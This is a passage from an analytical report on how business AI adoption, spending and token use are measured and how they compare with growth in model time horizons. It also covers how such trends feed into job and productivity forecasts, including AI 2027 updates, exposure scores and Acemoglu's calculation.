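Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 would remove the jump, but that would be correct only if the old question always missed the same proportion of users. The figures jumped by a factor of about 1.5 in professional services and 2.6 in manufacturing, so the right multiplier depends on which firms use AI and what they use it for, and both have probably changed since 2023.

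McKinsey's long-running series has the same problem. In 2017, it counted only organisations that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale. Tinkoff and colleagues note that the definition changed in 2018, 2020 and 2025. The AI Index presents the rise from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025 as growth in adoption, although the 2024 figure counts organisations that had "adopted" AI and the 2025 figure counts those that "regularly" used it. The newer definition sounds stricter, so the true increase may have been larger.

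The largest errors come from combining figures from different sources. Comparing the Census Bureau's 3.7% for 2023 with Ramp's 55.9% for 2026 would suggest that adoption grew 15-fold in three years, about four times the growth in the Bureau's own series.

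## How heavily firms use AI, and how that compares with capability growth

Adoption rates miss most of the recent growth in business use because they count each firm once, however much it uses AI. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), average monthly spending on tokens among Ramp's customers grew 13-fold between January 2025 and spring 2026, while the share of customers paying for AI nearly doubled. If the average includes customers who don't pay for AI, spending per paying customer rose about 6.5-fold. Total AI spending probably rose by less, because tokens are only one part of it and probably one of the fastest-growing.

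### Spending per employee

Among Ramp customers that paid for AI in September 2026, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee. In the top 1%, the median was $9,567.53, or 609 times as much. At that rate, the median firm would spend $188 per employee over a year, and the median firm in the top 1% would spend about $115,000, which is comparable to a professional's salary.

The table shows three groups of paying firms over four months. The July figures appear in PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) and in TechInformed. The October figures come from Kharazian.

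| 2026 | Median paying firm | Median of the top 10% | Median of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $12 | about $650 | $7,401 |
| August | $14.74 | $740 | $8,568 |
| September | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 |
| October | $16.32 | $801 | about $10,200 |

Kharazian calls growth in the first two groups relatively sluggish, which is true in dollars. In percentage terms, the median firm's spending rose by about 36% from July to October, nearly as much as the 38% rise in the top 1%, while the top 10% rose by 23%. These rates are approximate because Ramp's sample grew over the period and Ramp revises earlier months. For example, Kharazian puts October's median 93 cents above September's, which implies $15.39 for September instead of $15.70.

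AI spending by the heaviest spenders had also been flat before July. The top 1% of firms spent $7,500 per employee per month, and the median firm spent $11.38 (Dina, 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). In November, spending per employee fell in all three groups (Kharazian, 2026, *Addressing myths on business AI spend*), possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

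Ramp's figure for the top 1% includes payments for cloud computing and for tokens bought directly from developers, so it does not measure how much AI each employee uses. For example, a five-person startup that sells an AI service pays for the tokens its customers use, and dividing that bill by five gives a very large amount per employee. Kharazian describes the top 1% as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so many of them may also be paying for their customers' use.

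Dividing a large firm's AI spending by all its employees understates how much it spends per user. In July, businesses with 100 or more employees spent a median of $3 per employee, compared with $23 in those with fewer than 25, although large businesses are more likely to pay for AI. A company with 200 employees that spends $600 a month could be buying $20 subscriptions for only 30 of them.

Heavy use is concentrated in a few firms and one kind of work. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

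Firms also take time to become heavy users. In Kharazian's December figures, a typical firm's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year and by 6.8% a month by month eighteen. Compounded over twelve months, the first rate would multiply spending by about 13 and the second by about 2.2. New adopters should therefore keep raising total spending for a year or more after the adoption rate levels off.

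### Token volume and price

Spending can stay flat while use grows quickly if the price per token falls. In the week ending 23 October 2026, firms that monitor their tokens through Ramp spent 8.9% more and used 37.1% more tokens than four weeks earlier. The average price per token therefore fell by about a fifth (1.089/1.371 ≈ 0.79). The same calculation is possible for Anthropic and OpenAI, using each developer's share of spending and volume.

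| | Spending | Token volume | Implied price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | +8.9% | +37.1% | −21% |
| Anthropic | +28% | +46% | −12% |
| OpenAI | −14% | +27% | −32% |

Firms used about a quarter more OpenAI tokens while paying the company less, so spending alone was a misleading measure of how much they used its models.

However, two weeks can give a misleading picture of a month. Kharazian found that token spending over all of October rose by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, very different from the −14% and +28% in the table. The fall in price seems more reliable, because Kharazian also reports a 21% drop over the month, close to the 19% a month implied by Epoch AI's estimate for a fixed level of performance. A shift to weaker models probably didn't cause the drop, since the most capable models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%.

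Ramp's own price series shows larger falls: 42.4% for OpenAI and 15.7% for Anthropic. Ramp does not explain why these differ from the changes implied by its spending and volume figures. The sample includes only firms that use Ramp's tool for managing token costs, and these firms are probably keener than most to find savings. Ramp also sells the tool, so it benefits when companies worry about their AI bills.

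Token volume is an imperfect measure of use. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before giving a one-line answer, and an agent may spend an hour using tokens on a wrong approach. A 37% rise in volume could therefore mean a much smaller rise in finished work.

### Whether agents work around the clock

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly token use on Ramp fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of corporate card transactions (6.5%). Agents running constantly would do a seventh of their work (14.3%) on Sundays, so Sunday's share should have risen if autonomous agents accounted for a growing share of use.

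Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't rule out substantial autonomous use. Card transactions include travel and restaurant bills, which continue at weekends, so they may be a poor guide to when office staff use AI. If employees' own use on Sundays were only 3% of their weekly total, a Sunday share of 6.3% would mean constantly running agents used 29% of all tokens. The Sunday share also can't be used to detect an agent that works independently for six hours on a Tuesday.

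Computing capacity would allow far more round-the-clock use of AI. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, Stewart (2026) reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. Stewart calls it an open question whether there will be demand for so many.

### AI companies' revenue

AI companies' revenue covers far more customers than any payment company's data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, because firms that pay more are probably getting something more useful. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Stewart puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI in October. Six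 leading Chinese developers together earned about a tenth as much as the two American companies.

The combined revenue growth rate of Anthropic and OpenAI can rise even if neither company grows any faster. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. At those rates, the total grows about fourfold in a year if Anthropic starts with 10% of it, and almost sevenfold if Anthropic starts with half. Todd therefore treats the figure for early 2026 with caution, since Anthropic may slow down once it can no longer gain market share.

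Growth has since slowed sharply among Ramp's customers. Eightfold growth a year is about 19% a month, but their AI spending rose by 1.65% in October, equivalent to 22% a year. Ramp's data covers only a small part of the market. When it showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in April 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that customers do not pay for its large company deals by credit card (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*). The objection is only partly fair, because Ramp also records invoices and bank transfers. But if a large bank does not use Ramp, its contract with OpenAI is missing from the data however it pays.

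Revenue is also an imperfect measure of business use. It includes consumer subscriptions, and falling prices make it understate growth in usage. Many of the heaviest buyers are venture-backed, so some of the spending depends on investors' willingness to fund these firms as well as on what AI earns for them.

### What AI companies report about usage

AI companies can measure use directly. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) found that weekly messages on ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, had grown about eightfold in a year. The average worker sent only 30% more messages, so the number of workers sending them must have grown about sixfold, and most of the increase came from new users. The number of paid user accounts grew ninefold. This suggests that some companies bought accounts faster than their staff began to use them, although OpenAI may have measured messages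 and accounts over slightly different periods.

OpenAI also reported that the average organisation using its models through its programming interface consumed 320 times as many reasoning tokens as a year earlier. OpenAI released its first reasoning models only in September 2024, so hardly anyone was using them at the start of the comparison. Much of the increase probably reflects firms switching from older models, which did not produce reasoning tokens.

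The gap between heavy and ordinary users is much smaller in OpenAI's data than in Ramp's. A company at the 95th percentile sends twice as many ChatGPT messages per seat as the median company. In Ramp's data, the 95th percentile is 52 times the median. A person can type only so many messages in a day, while software that calls a model automatically has no such limit. OpenAI also divides only by the number of people with accounts, whereas Ramp divides by everyone on the payroll.

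OpenAI sampled only its own customers, so its data cannot show how many firms use no AI or have moved to a competitor. The company also has an interest in presenting use as deep and growing. Its claim that users save 40 to 60 minutes on each day they use ChatGPT comes from workers' own estimates in a survey of 9,000 people at almost 100 companies. METR's trials with developers give good reason to doubt such estimates.

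Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by the kind of work they involve. It is better for seeing which tasks people use AI for than for measuring how much of their working time involves AI. It covers only Anthropic's products, which programmers use heavily, and Anthropic chooses what to publish.

Epoch AI has less to gain from AI sales, though its clients include AI companies. Stewart reports Epoch AI's finding that near-daily use of AI more than doubled. Frequent use is a better sign of habit than having tried AI once, but the finding covers people's use of AI in general, and a person can use AI every day without their employer paying for it.

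### Comparing the two curves

The share of Ramp customers that pay for AI rose from 43.8% to 55.9% in the year to September 2026, a 1.6-fold increase in the odds. METR's trend implies that the time horizon grew about tenfold over the same year.

A simple model shows how both could be true. Suppose each firm starts paying for AI once models can do tasks of a certain length, and that this length differs enormously between firms. A marketing agency might pay for help with ten-minute tasks, while a builder might wait for a system that can plan a whole project. If these thresholds follow a logistic distribution on a logarithmic scale, then:

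odds of adoption = c × H^k

Here H is the time horizon, c is a constant, and k depends on how widely the thresholds are spread. Since the odds rose 1.63-fold while H rose tenfold, k is log₁₀(1.63), or 0.21. Each doubling of the horizon therefore raises the odds by 16%. Raising adoption from 55.9% to 90% would take about a sevenfold increase in the odds, or roughly four more tenfold increases in the horizon. At METR's pace, that would take four years.

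The model is too simple for forecasting, because it attributes every new customer to longer time horizons and ignores price, marketing and imitation. But it shows how time horizons can keep growing exponentially while adoption rises slowly.

Intensity of use is not capped at 100%, so its growth is easier to compare with growth in the time horizon. The first yearly figure for Ramp is based on the assumption that the 13-fold rise took 14 months.

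| Measure | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | about 10 times |
| Token spending on Ramp, from January 2025 | about 9 times |
| ChatGPT Enterprise messages, to late 2025 | 8 times |
| Leading AI companies' revenue, 2025 | 4.7 times |
| Odds that a Ramp customer pays for AI, to September 2026 | 1.6 times |
| ChatGPT Enterprise messages per worker, to late 2025 | 1.3 times |

Total use grew roughly as fast as the time horizon, while the number of adopters and each person's chatbot use grew much more slowly. The similar rates at the top of the table are partly a coincidence, since hours, dollars and messages have no common unit. The rates also cover different periods, and by October 2026 spending on Ramp had almost stopped growing while token volume was still rising fast.

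The comparison makes most sense for software, which dominates both METR's tasks and business spending on AI. Neither growth rate can be assumed to hold in the rest of the economy. In a construction firm, for example, the length of task a model can finish and spending on tokens may not have grown nearly as fast.

### Does adoption rise after jumps in capability?

AI adoption among firms was flat at 45% in November 2025, with slight declines in finance and technology. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* suggested that adoption had grown quickly earlier in the year because models had improved greatly, and that this effect had faded. Ramp said growth would speed up only if models improved or early adopters worked out the best uses for others to copy.

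The record since early 2025 gives this idea mixed support.

| Model releases | What happened next on Ramp |
|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Adoption levelled off in spring |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Adoption was flat in November |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, November and December 2025 | Adoption rose 1.3 points a month until March |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Adoption was 56% in July and 55.9% in September |

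The first row draws on *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025), which reported the pause after ten months of growth. Only the releases of late 2025 preceded a clear acceleration in adoption, but that could also be because companies often start new budgets in January. The last row compares figures from different versions of Ramp's sample, so it could hide a small rise.

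The claim is also hard to disprove. Ramp did not say how soon adoption should respond, and developers release models so often that any increase will come soon after a release. ECI scores rose fairly steadily over the period, so the flat months are hard to attribute to a pause in progress. These flat months hardly matter over a longer period. The St. Louis Fed describes adoption on Ramp as jumping after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and rising steadily since.

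Better models may have more effect on which AI supplier firms choose and how much they spend than on whether they adopt AI at all. Between January and March 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 30.6%, a gain of almost 14 percentage points, while overall AI adoption rose by less than four points. So at least ten of the 14 points came, on balance, from firms that were already paying for AI.

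Ramp's other explanation, that firms copy successful uses, fits the flat months better. In November 2025, adoption rose in retail, construction and manufacturing, where fewer firms had been using AI. These firms were more likely catching up with earlier adopters, since models had not suddenly become better at construction.

### Why use lags behind capability

As in AI research, speeding up one task in a firm moves the bottleneck elsewhere. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, calls the tasks that AI cannot yet do "weak links". Suppose a software company needs ten days to deliver a feature, three for coding and seven for deciding what to build, reviewing the work and getting approval. If AI makes coding ten times faster, delivery takes 7.3 days. Another tenfold increase in coding speed shortens it only to 7.03 days.

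To gain more, the company has to reorganise the other seven days. The electrification of American factories suggests how long that can take. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took about 20 more years to reach half. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with a single large electric motor brought little gain. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole factory, but they often had to wait until they built a new one to do so.

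AI should spread faster than electricity did, because a company can subscribe in minutes without rebuilding anything. More than half of Ramp's customers were paying for AI less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. But a company can subscribe without changing how it works, much as early factories replaced their steam engine with a single large electric motor and kept the same layout.

Jones expects weak links to slow AI's economic effects but not prevent them. US income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet transformed the economy. If AI eventually removes almost all the weak links, growth could exceed 5% a year, but Jones thinks this would take decades. After finishing the article, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which would have an interest in a more optimistic forecast.

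Several more practical obstacles add to the delay:

- **Habits.** In OpenAI's 2025 data, 14% of people who used ChatGPT Enterprise each month had never tried a reasoning model, and 19% had never used its data analysis. Their employers had already paid for both.
- **Data.** A model cannot answer questions about a company's contracts or customers until someone connects it to the right records. OpenAI reports that about a fifth of Enterprise messages went through versions of ChatGPT that users had set up with their own instructions or files.
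- **Reliability.** If employees have to check everything a model produces, the firm may save little time until success rates are high.
- **Regulation.** A hospital or bank may need to satisfy its regulators before it lets a model influence treatment or lending, and a person usually remains responsible for the decision.
- **Cost.** Ordinary subscriptions have a fixed price, but agents can run up large bills. TechInformed reports that products charging by use account for 36% of spending on AI features within other software, up from 24% a year earlier. The median business billed this way spends about 11 times as much on such features as one that pays only per user.

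These delays will not all shrink at the same rate. Falling prices could remove much of the cost problem within a year or two, and better models should need less checking. But faster models do little to shorten a regulatory review or help merge two departments.

### Productivity and profits

Any large gains firms make from AI should eventually appear in their accounts. In *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, the investment company Apollo sees "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector. Its economist Torsten Slok compared the seven largest technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with the other 493.

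Revenue per worker at the seven tech giants rose from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026, according to Wheatley's *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing benefits* (2026). At the other 493 firms, it has stayed at about $550,000 since 2019. Profit margins are near 30% at the seven and close to 10% at the others, where they have been roughly flat, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026).

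The seven companies' results are weak evidence that using AI raises productivity, because these companies also sell it. When Nvidia sells more chips, its revenue per worker rises whether or not its own staff use AI well. *Nine Charts on the AI Boom* (Kedrosky, 2026) also attributes the rise in revenue per worker partly to layoffs.

We would also expect the flat margins at the other 493 companies if they spend as little on AI as the median Ramp customer. That customer spends $188 per employee a year, or 0.03% of revenue if revenue is $550,000 per worker. Even if every dollar spent on AI brought in ten dollars of profit, margins would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart. Some of the 493 surely spend more, but even an excellent return on light use probably would not be visible in large companies' accounts.

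Competition can also hide the gains. If every insurer uses AI to handle claims more cheaply and cuts its prices, customers benefit while profit margins stay the same. Revenue per worker might not rise either, even though each worker handles more claims.

Broader data show improvement, but it began too early to credit to AI alone. *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an analysis by Jeremy Pearce, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Among US public companies, inflation-adjusted revenue per worker grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.7% a year in the previous decade. Operating margins rose from about 16% to 18%. These results seem to contradict Apollo's, but Pearce included the large technology companies and weighted margins by sales, which gives the biggest companies the most influence.

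More than half of the period Pearce covers also came before firms could have made much use of language models. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly argues that the wider economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

Even if OpenAI's estimates of time saved are right, the savings are too small to explain a national productivity boom. At the end of 2025, companies had about 7 million ChatGPT seats worldwide. If all of them had been in the United States, they would have covered about 4% of workers, and saving each of those workers 50 minutes of an eight-hour day would have saved less than half a per cent of all hours worked. Other AI products would add to this, but people also spend some of the time they save on things that don't increase the firm's output.

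Ramp's data seem to show a much larger benefit, but it is risky to credit AI with the difference in revenue. In Ramp's spring report, the 25% of customers that spent most on AI had more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while revenue at businesses that spent nothing on it grew by 15%. Ramp said the two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT. But a later Ramp study described by TechInformed found that AI adopters were already growing faster than other firms before they adopted it, and were more likely to have venture funding. The two studies define their groups differently, so both findings may be correct, but the second suggests that firms may spend more on AI because they are growing quickly and have more money.

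Slok also argues that most large companies do not need the latest models and will not pay for them. But in Kharazian's December data, expensive frontier models account for 25% of a firm's AI spending in the first month after it has spent $100 on AI, and 64% by month 21. However, the data cover Ramp's customers, who are more enthusiastic about technology than most companies, and some of the least interested may have stopped buying AI before month 21.

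Apollo does not rule out later gains. Its *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector* had already warned that companies might wait a long time for a return. A month after the October analysis, *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026) described Slok as cautiously optimistic. Kotlikoff also reports that AI is on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028. Building data centres adds to economic output straight away, so AI can raise GDP for several years before the firms that use it become more productive.

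## How the trends become forecasts about jobs

Job forecasts usually start from a capability trend, a list of tasks that AI could do, or a survey of what people expect. Each method relies on at least one assumption with little data behind it, so forecasters who agree about how fast models are improving can still disagree widely about employment.

### From a working week to a working month

A common milestone for AI is a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in spring 2026, which is about the longest horizon METR's old task suite could measure. Going from 16 hours to a month takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That would take about 12 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, putting the milestone in spring 2027, or about 24 months at the original doubling time of seven months, putting it in spring 2028.

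Both dates assume a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter, so they need another 2.3 doublings to reach the same length. Requiring 80% reliability therefore adds about eight months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, which fits this ratio.

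The table shows when the horizon would reach a month from four starting points.

| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, spring 2026 | 50% | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 50% | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3 hours, April 2026 | 80% | 5.8 | January 2028 | September 2029 |
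| 16 minutes on OpenAI researchers' own tasks, October 2026 | 80% | 9.3 | July 2029 | March 2032 |

The last row assumes that success on OpenAI's internal tasks will improve as fast as test results have, but so far it has improved more slowly. At the pace of March to October 2026, the 80% horizon on those tasks would not reach a month until the 2040s, although the 50% horizon would do so by mid-2029.

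Small changes in method also change the forecast date. A reader commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* used a 125-day doubling time and a trend line ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and got February 2029 for month-long tasks at 80% reliability. The same doubling time gives April 2028 if we start from the three hours reached in April 2026. The error of up to 2.3-fold that ErnestScribbler considered in the human times would shift any of these dates by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

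The most important assumption is that a model with a month-long horizon could do a month of somebody's job. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of that job, and its reasons, such as the narrow range of its tasks, apply to longer horizons too.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because some jobs consist of short tasks. A model with a ten-minute horizon could take over much of the work of a support agent who answers ten-minute queries all day, if it were reliable enough. For such jobs, the success rate on short tasks matters far more than when models can finish a month-long one.

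### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses capability trends to predict when AI could replace particular kinds of workers. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone and still keep its programmers.

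Forecasting when this milestone will arrive from time horizons requires an assumption about how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at the faster pace, without any change in the models. The same update moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

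*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows how long a horizon is enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. It also notes that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. At a steady 3.6-month doubling time, an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026 would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in early 2029, so a forecast of mid-2028 requires growth to accelerate further.

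They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Starting from 1.5, uplift would rise to 2, then 3, then 5. This avoids converting test tasks into jobs, but the data come partly from employees' own estimates, and METR's trials give good reason to distrust such estimates.

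In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts to much earlier dates (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will be good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated a twofold speed-up. Lifland and colleagues credit AI with 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, so they calculate that AI is making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. A surprise that large could mean that their model was wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. METR's figure for all developers was 1.4, which the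 same conversion would reduce to 1.3.

Several simpler extrapolations in the update point to similar dates. Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extrapolating from self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. These methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

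This forecast is about what AI will be able to do. To affect employment, an AI that could do all office work would still need buyers, computing capacity and permission to act, and the 35% to 65% does not cover any of these.

*AI 2027* is more cautious about jobs than its reputation suggests. For late 2026, it describes AI taking some jobs and creating others, with turmoil in the market for junior programmers. Its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027, but its median forecasts were later.

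By July 2026, progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 75% of the predicted pace, according to an update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Revenue, however, exceeded the prediction. Todd notes that the scenario predicted annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

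### How researchers score exposure

Economists more often start from the tasks that make up each job. They measure an occupation's exposure, which is the share of its tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.

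"GPTs are GPTs" used ratings of O*NET task descriptions by both people and GPT-4. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took, with no loss of quality. A second category covered tasks that would meet this threshold only with extra software built around the model. The rest counted as not exposed.

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four would be exposed only with extra software, and three are not exposed. The bookkeeper's exposure is 30% if we count only the first group, 70% if we count the first two, and 50% if each task in the second group counts as half. Two studies can therefore report very different exposure for the same job even if their ratings of what AI can do are identical.

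These scores also rely on raters' judgments of whether AI could help with a task, usually made from a one-line description and without watching anyone do the work. Unless researchers weight tasks by time, a task that takes ten minutes a month counts as much as one that fills every morning. The ratings also go out of date as models improve.

Even a perfect exposure score would not be enough to predict whether employment will rise or fall. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a tax return by 30%. If labour is half of an accounting firm's costs and the firm passes on the whole saving, its price drops by 15%. The firm then has to sell 43% more returns (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) to keep all its staff busy. Most people need only one tax return a year, so the firm would probably need fewer people. Lower prices might raise demand for custom software much more, because many projects are too expensive at today's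 prices.

The effect on employment and wages also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it handles the routine half of a job, the remaining work may require more skill and pay better. If it handles the difficult half, people with less training can do the rest, which could increase the number of jobs but lower wages.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, used exposure to estimate AI's effect on the whole US economy. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) covers the following ten years and multiplies a few numbers together:

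productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average saving in total cost

1. About 20% of US job tasks are exposed to AI, a figure Acemoglu took from the work of Eloundou and colleagues.
2. About 23% of exposed tasks will be worth automating within ten years. This comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, which means software that interprets images. Multiplying the two shares leaves 4.6% of tasks.
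3. AI saves an average of 27% of the labour cost on those tasks. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
4. The productivity gain is 4.6% of 14.4%, or about 0.66% over the decade.

Acemoglu then lowered the result because AI takes on the easiest tasks first and later ones are harder for it to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the final estimate at roughly 0.05% a year, compared with average US productivity growth of about 2% a year since 1947. GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, more than productivity, because firms would also invest more.

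The same inputs give a rough workforce forecast. Saving 27% of the labour on 4.6% of tasks frees about 1.2% of working time, equivalent to around two million US jobs if output stayed the same. The calculation dates from when GPT-4 was among the best models, so it is now mainly useful for seeing how much each input matters.

| Exposed tasks | Worth automating | Labour saved on them | Working time freed | Productivity gain over ten years |
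|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 1.2% | 0.7% (Acemoglu) |
| 20% | 23% | 18% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 23% | 27% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 6.8% | 3.6% |

The 18% in the second row is the estimated time that returning developers saved in METR's second trial. The estimate is very uncertain, but it shows that newer evidence does not raise every input. The 50% for exposed tasks is close to what Eloundou and colleagues found when they included software built around language models. Much of that software did not exist in 2023, but firms can now buy it.

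The share worth automating is the weakest input because the 23% estimate is for computer vision, not language models. A factory that wanted software to inspect its products usually had to pay for a system trained on its own images, which made sense only at a large scale. Developers of general-purpose language models can spread their costs over millions of customers, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. The share for language models is therefore probably well above 23%, although nobody has measured it for current models.

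A task can be expensive to automate even when tokens are cheap. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Few employers could justify that for ordinary office work, and a business also has to pay for setting up the system and checking its output.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues more broadly that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could change it. The formula covers only tasks people already do, so it misses new products and faster scientific research. This omission could easily matter more than any of the formula's inputs. If AI-assisted research raised yearly productivity growth from 2% to 2.1%, productivity would be about 1% higher after ten years, which is more than Acemoglu's entire estimate.

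Acemoglu's low estimate is consistent with the economic data so far, since AI has had no large measured effect on GDP or employment. But the data are also consistent with much faster growth later in the decade, so the first two years cannot show whether his estimate is right.

### What executives and forecasters expect

Other forecasts come from surveys of people who may know something these calculations leave out. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives predicted that over three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. They therefore expected more than half of the productivity gain to come from higher output rather than lower employment. Employees in a companion survey expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

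These small numbers can be consistent with Stanford HAI's finding that a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. That finding is the share of organisations that expect any cut, while these numbers are the average size of the cut across all firms. If a third of equally large firms cut 2% of their staff and the rest cut nobody, total employment would fall by about 0.7%.

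Executives can report their own plans, so they are a good source on next year's hiring. They are less able to predict what models will do in three years or how many jobs new competitors will create. Treating the 0.7% figure as a forecast means assuming, in effect, that executives can foresee both.

AI researchers know the technology better, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents did not have a settled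 view.

Researchers have also been badly wrong about specific capabilities. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Forecasting panels ask more precise questions, so their answers are easier to score. Todd belongs to one called LEAP, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). The table shows some of the forecasts Todd reviewed and what happened.

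| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
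| Effect on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | No large effect by late 2026 | No large effect |

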